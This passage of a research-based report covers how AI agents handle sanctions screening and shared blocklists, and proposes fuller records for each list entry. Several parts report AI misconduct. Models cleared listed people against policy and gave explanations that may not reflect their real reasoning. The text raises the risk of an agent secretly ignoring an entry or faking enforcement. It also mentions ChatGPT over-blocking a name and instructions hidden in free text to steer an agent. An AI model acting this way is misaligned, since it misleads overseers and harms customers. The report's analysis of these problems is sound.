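Some of these mistakes look easy to prevent with two programmed checks, one that compares the dates and one that rejects any decision that contradicts the model's own findings. If the models had judged the names as before, those checks would have left about three misses for DeepSeek, one for Qwen and 11 for Gemma. Huyut recommends a combination of this kind but did not test it. He also used fairly small models with their reasoning switched off, and larger ones may do better.

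The conventional software caused more misses than any of the models. It raised no alert for 83 of the 1,200 listed people, so an agent that only investigates alerts would never check them. Of those 83, 62 had Arabic names in Turkish spelling, such as "Abdurrahman" for "Abd al-Rahman".

### Length, wording and repetition

Changing the wording of a model's instructions can change which mistakes it makes, even when its overall score barely moves. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell if two records described the same person, company or other entity. They used real records from 293 sources, mostly sanctions lists and registers of politicians and companies. An automatic search for better instructions raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, from 94.1% to 95.9%, but the share of true matches it missed rose from 1.3% to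 6.0%. A bank that looked only at the overall score would have adopted the new instructions and let more listed parties through.

That score, called F1, combines precision (the share of reported matches that are right) with recall (the share of true matches found). The conventional program scored 91.3% and the best model, GPT-4o from 2024, scored 99.0%. These scores make every method look better than it is, since answering "match" every time would score 87%. Newer models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, was right about 99% of the matches it reported but missed 8% of the true ones, compared with 0.6% for the conventional program.

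Smith and colleagues found that new wording made little difference to the stronger models they tested. Allen and Hatfield likewise found negligible differences among instructions with examples, without examples, and with step-by-step reasoning.

There is less evidence on the effect of list length. All three studies gave the model one pair of records or one alert at a time, so none shows how well an agent would apply a list of thousands of names that it had to read itself. An older test suggests caution. In July 2025, Jaroslawicz and colleagues reported in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* that the best model they tested followed 68% of 500 instructions to include particular keywords in a business report. Including keywords is a different task from spotting listed names, and current models may do much better.

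None of the three studies reports how often a model decides differently when given the same alert again. The researchers set the models to give their most probable answer, which reduces variation. A bank could still get different decisions after its supplier updates the model, as Huyut warns.

### What banks report

Banks already use agents on sanctions alerts, mainly to gather information. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, halved the time it spends on these alerts, according to its software supplier, Verafin. The bank makes the same claim in Crosman's *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (2026). Another supplier, SymphonyAI, claims that its agents cut manual work by 90% at an unnamed American institution (FinTech Global, *SymphonyAI agents cut sanctions workload by 90%*, 2026). The financial technology company FIS is building an agent with Anthropic that assembles evidence on suspected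 money laundering for an investigator to review. BMO and Amalgamated Bank are among the first institutions helping to develop it, according to CFOtech.

These figures measure time saved, not how many listed parties the agents cleared or how many innocent customers they delayed. Huyut did not test human analysts, so it is unclear how their miss rate compares with the 2% in his test. People do make mistakes at this stage. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that poor handling and escalation of alerts was among the main causes of the sanctions breaches that firms reported, according to WilmerHale's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Review of Firms’ Sanctions Systems and Controls* (2026).

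The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which regulates the city's banks, reports in *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) that most banks in Hong Kong use AI for risk or compliance work, but few let autonomous agents detect financial crime. It expects agents to work alongside investigators, with people setting thresholds and escalation rules. HKMA official Raymond Chan said that AI applications now sometimes make decisions, and that the regulator would never accept a bank blaming the machine for a problem (The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026)).

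### Can an agent notice a wrong entry?

An agent that reads the entry and can look things up may notice some mistakes. If a death record names a customer who visited a branch yesterday, the record is probably wrong. An agent might also find a UN notice removing someone who is still in the bank's copy of the list. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a shift towards identifying people by their life stories as well as their names, which could expose an entry that mixes up two people.

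An AI agent would still miss other mistakes. An airline's AI agent could not have discovered that an FBI agent had ticked the wrong box for Rahinah Ibrahim, because the evidence was secret. An AI agent also could not tell from a hash whether a picture had been listed by mistake, because the hash reveals nothing about the original picture.

The studies above do not measure this ability. Huyut treated every list entry as correct, and Smith and colleagues asked only whether two records belonged together.

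An agent's response to a suspected mistake should depend on whether the law requires the block. A bank may not release money frozen under OFAC's rules just because its agent doubts the listing. The agent should keep the funds blocked and send its evidence to the bank's compliance staff, who can contact OFAC. It should not take hard-to-reverse steps that the law doesn't require, such as closing the customer's other accounts, until a person has reviewed the case. A website that uses a list of hashes voluntarily, however, could let its agent suspend automatic removals for a disputed entry until staff review it.

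The agent's doubts about a listing can also be mistaken, or someone may have caused them deliberately. For example, a listed person has an incentive to publish a false delisting notice for the agent to find.

### What developers tell their models

AI developers publish general rules on how their models should treat instructions from the companies that deploy them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares such a company to a relatively trusted employer. Claude should generally follow an unusual or restrictive instruction if it plausibly has a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one. It should give instructions less benefit of the doubt the more harm they could do. Claude may raise concerns or openly decline, and should tell users what it cannot help with so that they can seek help elsewhere.

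The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on rank, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the deploying company's instructions, then the user's. A model should point out when a request seems to conflict with what the person is trying to achieve, and then respect their decision.

Both documents lead to much the same result for a doubtful entry. The agent should report its doubt to the bank, and should not secretly ignore the entry or pretend to have enforced it. Both leave a practical gap, because the agent can report a doubt only if the bank has given it a way to do so. If its only options are "clear" and "block", it has to choose one despite its doubt.

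### Should the agent have discretion?

Huyut's data included 20 people who were on the list but had the wrong birth dates. The policy required clearing them, and the date rule did, but DeepSeek and Gemma escalated all 20 and Qwen escalated 19. In a real bank, such a customer might be a listed man whose birth date a clerk had mistyped, and a model that departed from the policy would have caught him.

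But the same models also departed from the policy by clearing listed people over small discrepancies they were supposed to overlook. A bank cannot keep only the helpful departures, because it does not know in advance which ones will help. Two customers with identical records might also get different treatment, and neither could find out why from the written policy.

Discretion also makes auditing harder. Anyone can repeat a comparison of two dates and get the same answer. An agent's explanation is easier to read than a similarity score, but it may not be the actual reason for the decision. Someone who read only Qwen's reasons in those 17 cases would have found nothing wrong with them.

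*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) proposes a stricter format for money-laundering alerts. The model must cite its evidence and list what supports its conclusion separately from what contradicts it or is missing. Software then changes a detail of the case to check whether the recommendation and the reasons change too. For example, if an agent cleared Yunus Hasan because his date of birth differed from the one in the entry, it should no longer clear him on that ground once the software makes the dates match.

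These arguments favour giving an agent discretion to escalate alerts, but much less discretion to clear them. An unnecessary escalation takes up an investigator's time and delays a customer, but a person can still correct it. An alert cleared by mistake stays cleared if nobody reviews the agent's clearances.

### Do people check the agent's work?

Human review helps only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the system. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion against other evidence, gives reason to doubt that they will be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

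Findings about radiologists reading scans may not apply to bank staff reviewing names, and the published reports from banks do not include how often investigators overrule an agent. The Dutch police experts who could see colleagues' votes on abuse images agreed more often, but they may not have been deferring, and any deference was to people rather than to an AI agent. The HKMA requires banks to be able to explain how they manage risks that include over-reliance. In an opinion article, *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, Karataev (2026) argues that success increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust a machine's output.

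Deferring to the agent causes different harm depending on what it recommended. If it wrongly recommends a block and the investigator agrees, an innocent customer stays blocked, and a person appears to have confirmed the decision. If it wrongly clears a listed party, there may be no investigator to disagree, because the agent was meant to reduce the number of alerts sent to people.

From July 2027, an EU regulation on money laundering will require "meaningful human intervention" when banks use AI to decide whether to accept, refuse or keep a customer. Customers will be able to get an explanation and challenge the decision. It is not settled whether clearing an alert counts as such a decision. Huyut argues that if it does, human reviewers should sample the alerts the model cleared, since people already see the ones it escalated.

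## How should a list be kept if an AI agent will enforce it?

Email administrators have the longest experience with shared lists that machines enforce. The first public blocklist of spammers' addresses appeared in 1997, and by 2012 there were more than 700. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012), known to engineers as RFC 6471, explains how to run one. Its advice is not binding and is based on the experience of a spam research group rather than on experiments.

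### What email administrators learned

A mail server can check the sender's internet address against a blocklist and reject the message if the address is listed. Lewis and Sergeant let list keepers choose any inclusion criteria, as long as they publish the criteria and list only entries that meet them. They even accept "spite listings" of people who have insulted the list keeper, if the criteria disclose the practice. That is tolerable when a mail administrator can switch to another list, but a bank has no alternative to the SDN List.

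Keepers must also disclose how broad their entries are. Some keepers list a whole range of addresses because a few sent spam, which also blocks addresses that sent none. An administrator who knows this can treat a match as one sign of spam among several instead of rejecting the message outright.

Entries should normally expire unless the reason for them still exists. Lewis and Sergeant report that on some automated lists, errors become more common as more time passes since the last detection. They give no figures, but Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, measured one likely cause. Internet providers often give one address to several customers, at once or in turn, so an entry meant for a spammer can block somebody else. Of 151 public blocklists, 53–60% contained such addresses. One entry could affect as many as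 78 legitimate users, and the effect could last up to 44 days.

A keeper should answer removal requests within two days and must answer within seven. It must not charge for removal or use its own list to block e-mailed removal requests. Some keepers remove any address on request, without asking why, because their software will quickly catch a spammer who starts again. A sanctions office could not safely do this, since a listed party might need only a few minutes to move its money.

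A list of blocked IP addresses should always include 127.0.0.2 and never include 127.0.0.1, so that looking up both shows whether the list is working. If a lookup doesn't find 127.0.0.2, the list is probably down. If it finds 127.0.0.1, the list is probably reporting every address as blocked.

Some keepers have closed their lists by making every address on the internet count as listed, to force administrators to stop using them. Any mail server that still consulted such a list could then reject all its incoming mail. Lewis and Sergeant require keepers to give warning, preferably for a month or more, and never to list the whole internet. They also advise keeping the list's domain name registered indefinitely, so that a new owner cannot decide what gets blocked for everyone who still relies on the list.

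Old copies of a list can stay in use even after an orderly closure. IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, published a blocklist for social media servers and described the file's location as permanent. Its *Deprecation Notice CARIAD Domain Observatory Transition* (2026) announced the end of the service and pointed users to replacement files. IFTAS told users it would retire the old file on 30 September 2026. Software that still pointed to that location could go on enforcing an outdated list.

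A company could test an AI agent in a similar way, using one fictitious supplier that the agent must always stop and another that it must always accept. This is an inference from email practice. Passing would show that the agent was consulting a working list, but not that it could judge difficult names.

### When lists copy one another

Mastodon is software for running a social network on thousands of independent servers that exchange posts. A server's moderators can block another server entirely, and many share their blocklists. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang et al., 2025) examined 1,807 servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 published their blocklists, and 169 of those gave reasons.

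The researchers also interviewed 12 people, nearly all of them moderators. Several wanted "receipts", meaning records of who had blocked a server, when, and on what evidence. One wanted to know whether a block was inherited from another list. Some moderators already kept private notes to help them remember or reconsider decisions later. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these wishes are, and the study did not measure whether the blocks were right.

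Some shared lists rely on consensus instead of one person's judgement. In *fediverse blocklists*, Seirdy describes a list that included servers blocked by at least 11 of 20 chosen sources. A later version gives the threshold as 15 of 27. Seirdy may raise the threshold after adding a source that closely resembles another, because two lists that share their entries should not count as two full votes.

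Copying between sources can make wrong entries much more likely. Suppose a list adds any server that at least three of its five sources block, and each source wrongly blocks 2% of harmless servers. If the sources decide independently, a harmless server has about one chance in 13,000 of getting onto the list. If two of the sources copy a third, one mistake by that third source is enough, and the chance rises to one in 50. These numbers are invented, but real lists overlap. The Nexus of Privacy's *Blocklists in the ActivityPub fediverse* describes a list that merges three others, including Seirdy's. A moderator who finds a server on both the merged list and Seirdy's may be seeing the same judgement twice.

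The Nexus' *Blocklists in the fediverse* relays a suggestion to count connected sources, such as servers with the same moderators, as one source. An enforcer can do this only if each entry names whoever made the original decision.

Even a list that reflects genuine agreement may not suit everyone who enforces it. IFTAS's consensus list includes Threads, Meta's social network, because many large servers block it. IFTAS warns administrators who want to stay connected to Threads to make an exception before they apply the list. An agent told only to enforce the list would block Threads even if its administrator wanted to stay connected.

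### A record for each entry

A name on a list does not show why it is there, which is roughly how *Fediverse Blocklists* (Gehl, 2025) describes the basic problem. This report proposes storing eight fields with each entry to address it. US government purchasing already comes close to this. Under FAR's *9.404 Exclusions in the System for Award Management* (2026), the record of a company barred from federal contracts must contain its name, address and identification number, the agency responsible, the cause, the effect, an end date and a telephone contact. It has no separate field for the strength of the evidence.

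In the table, "evidence" means that someone has measured the problem or tested a similar remedy. "Inference" means that the failure happened, but nobody has shown that the field would have prevented it.

| Field | What it contains | A failure it could have prevented | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Registration number, date of birth or similar details | Officials searching by name could miss a barred contractor that had renamed itself | Evidence |
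| Scope | Who and what the entry covers | ChatGPT blocked answers about everyone called David Mayer | Inference |
| Reason | Which inclusion criterion the listed party meets, and how | An FBI agent put Rahinah Ibrahim on the No Fly List by misreading a form | Inference |
| Authority | Who made the original decision, and under what power | Officials recorded living immigrants as dead | Inference |
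| Strength of evidence | A grade, such as suspicion, finding or conviction | Police act on watchlist entries without knowing how strong the case is | Inference |
| Permitted action | What an enforcer may do after a match | A word list meant for search suggestions deleted whole web pages from C4 | Evidence, from filters that check a match before deleting |
| Date of review | When the entry lapses unless someone renews it | A UN entry outlived the man it described by 13 years | Evidence for internet addresses; inference for people |
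| Contact for disputes | Who can correct the entry, and how soon they must reply | Meta upheld 210 appeals over a Colombian cartoon without removing the entry | Inference |

The fields only help if people fill them in honestly. The agent who misread the form would have had to write a reason for putting Ibrahim on the No Fly List, and might have noticed that he had none. But someone willing to enter a false date of death could also enter a false reason. The authority field would at least make it easier to find out who ordered the entry. A review date also needs a consequence, since the UN committee reviewed the dead man's entry in 2021 and still kept it.

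The evidence is strongest for recording an identification number for each listed party. GAO's *Federal Procurement* (2005) found that about 99% of six agencies' records on barred contractors lacked one. The government made the number compulsory in 2006, but GAO's *Excluded Parties List System* (2009) found that agencies were still leaving it out. Some purchasing systems were not connected to the list. GAO's investigators bought more than $3,000 worth of body armour from a company barred for falsifying safety tests, and no warning appeared.

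The studies of AI screening described earlier did not test records like this one, so the claim that all eight fields help an AI agent is an inference.

### An invented purchase

In this invented example, a hospital's purchasing agent is about to order $18,000 worth of ventilator valves from Tarnwick Medical Ltd. The hospital belongs to an association of 60 hospitals, which keeps a voluntary list of suppliers suspected of selling counterfeit parts. One entry is "Tarnwick Medical Supplies".

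If the list contains only names, the agent has to guess whether a supplier with a similar name is the listed company. If it refuses the order, an innocent company may lose a sale and the ventilators stay out of use. If it places the order, it risks buying counterfeit valves. Searching the internet for the supplier would not settle the question, because the entry has only a name to compare the results with. The log would record only the two similar names and the agent's guess. If a member of staff overruled the agent, the other 59 hospitals would learn nothing from it.

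Now suppose the association keeps a full record:

- **Identifiers:** company number, registered address and bank account
- **Scope:** ventilator parts from this company, or from any other firm at its address
- **Reason:** suspected counterfeit valves in a delivery in March 2026
- **Authority:** the association's safety panel, which made the decision itself
- **Strength of evidence:** one failed laboratory test, which the supplier disputes
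- **Permitted action:** hold new orders and ask a human buyer
- **Date of review:** lapses on 31 March 2027 unless the panel renews it
- **Contact for disputes:** the panel's secretary, who must reply within two working days

| What the agent finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The company number, address and bank account all differ from those in the entry | Proceeds |
| It cannot find the supplier's company number | Pauses and asks the supplier; after a day, asks a buyer |
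| The company number differs, but the address is the same | Holds the order and asks a buyer |
| All the identifiers match, and the order is for ventilator parts | Holds the order and asks a buyer |
| All the identifiers match, but the order is for bed linen | Proceeds, because the entry does not cover linen |
| All the identifiers match an entry on a sanctions list that binds the hospital | Refuses and alerts the compliance staff |

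An ordinary program, not a language model, should compare company numbers, since the language models in Huyut's test wrongly cleared about 2% of listed people. The program should take the supplier's number from the official company register, because a dishonest supplier could print another firm's number on its invoice. It should also compare addresses, because GAO found a barred owner who had won new contracts through a new company at the old address. An owner who changed the company, address and bank account would still get through.

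The agent logs the entry's reference number and version, when it last updated the list, the details it compared and where it found them, what it did, and which buyer it asked. If it holds the order, it tells the supplier why and whom to contact. The buyer can then decide whether one disputed test justifies choosing another supplier.

### Getting a correction to every copy

Suppose the laboratory had mixed up two samples and the counterfeit valves actually came from another company. Tarnwick Medical Supplies proves this to the panel, which deletes the entry, but the 60 hospitals may still have it.

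FediBlockHole, a program that Mastodon moderators use to copy shared blocklists to their servers, added and updated blocks but never removed them, so a block could remain after every source had dropped it. A draft change adds retractions, which are explicit notices that a source no longer recommends a block. Under this change, the program marks each block from a source that issues retractions with that source's address, so that a retraction removes only that source's blocks.

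An explicit correction notice is safer than inferring a correction from a missing entry. When a source is offline, all its entries seem to be missing, and a program that treats missing entries as corrections might remove every block based on that source. The draft also keeps a block that one source has withdrawn if any other source still recommends it. This prevents one source from overriding the rest, but it also preserves a mistake that other sources have copied.

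For the hospitals, the correction could work like this:

1. The panel publishes a retraction with the entry's reference number.
2. Each hospital's software deletes its copy and confirms that it has done so. The panel contacts any hospital that does not confirm.
3. Anyone who copied the entry to another list can recognise it by its reference number and the panel's name, and deletes it there too.
4. Each hospital searches its log for the number, reviews the orders that the entry stopped, and tells the supplier the result.
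5. The panel rechecks its other entries from the same laboratory.

Lewis and Sergeant describe one email list keeper that goes further than the last step. When a detection method proves faulty, the keeper deletes every entry that method produced. The other steps combine practices from several kinds of list, and nobody has tested them together.

Looking up each supplier on the association's own list at the moment of purchase would avoid stale copies, but the list keeper would see every check, as with shared hashes. As a compromise, IFTAS encourages servers to subscribe to updates instead of importing a file once. Its founder, Jaz-Michael King, told Gehl that mistakes are inevitable and that anyone who advises others to cut a connection has a duty to tell them when to restore it.

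### Objections to fuller records

**Workload.** Volunteers and small charities keep many lists, and the work is already hard. IFTAS discontinued FediCheck, a tool that updated servers' blocklists automatically, as one of several services it could not sustain or lacked the support to continue. But a keeper can usually set the authority, permitted action, review period and contact once for a whole list, and can often set a default scope. Each entry then needs only its own identifiers, reason and strength of evidence, and a short code may be enough for the last two. A keeper could not write an explanation for each of 12 million image hashes, but could use a code for "part of a known series", which would help a moderator who sees nothing illegal in the picture.

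If the keeper of a list waits for a complete record before adding a dangerous supplier, the supplier can win work in the meantime. In 2006 the US government took more than a month to list a suspended construction company, and another department checked the list during that time, found nothing and gave the company work. US agencies now have three working days to enter a full record after barring a company. To avoid delay, an urgent entry could start with identifiers, scope, authority, a permitted action that is easy to reverse and an early expiry date. The keeper would then add the reason and strength of evidence or let the entry lapse.

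Lewis and Sergeant warn that abusers can exploit an expiry policy that is too explicit. A counterfeiter who knew the exact date might wait for it. The keeper can instead publish the usual period and renew an entry if the problem continues. False removal requests are another risk, and IFTAS requires an appeal to come from an e-mail address at the listed domain. Someone could also hide an instruction to an AI agent in free text, such as a reason or a supplier's reply, so the agent should act only on fixed codes and leave the text for people to read. NLnet's *FediMod FIRES* describes a project to share moderation advice with common labels, which could supply such codes. The keeper can still publish identifiers, scope and permitted action because they don't reveal how to avoid detection, although a listed party can try to change its identity.

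A full explanation of why an entry is on a list could expose an informant or show spammers which mailbox is a trap. Lewis and Sergeant recommend a public history of each entry but let the keeper leave out such details. A watchlist agency would probably withhold the reason from enforcers and instead give them a grade for the evidence, which they would have to take on trust. It could still supply the authority, permitted action, review date and a contact.

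When the law requires a block, the agent must apply it even if the evidence for the entry is weak or its review is overdue. The entry's identifiers still prevent false matches, and its scope and permitted-action fields discourage over-compliance by showing where the legal duty ends. Some mandatory lists also allow exceptions. In 2004, for example, the US Army and Air Force issued written waivers to keep buying from barred contractors for compelling reasons. The permitted-action field should name the person who can grant such a waiver.
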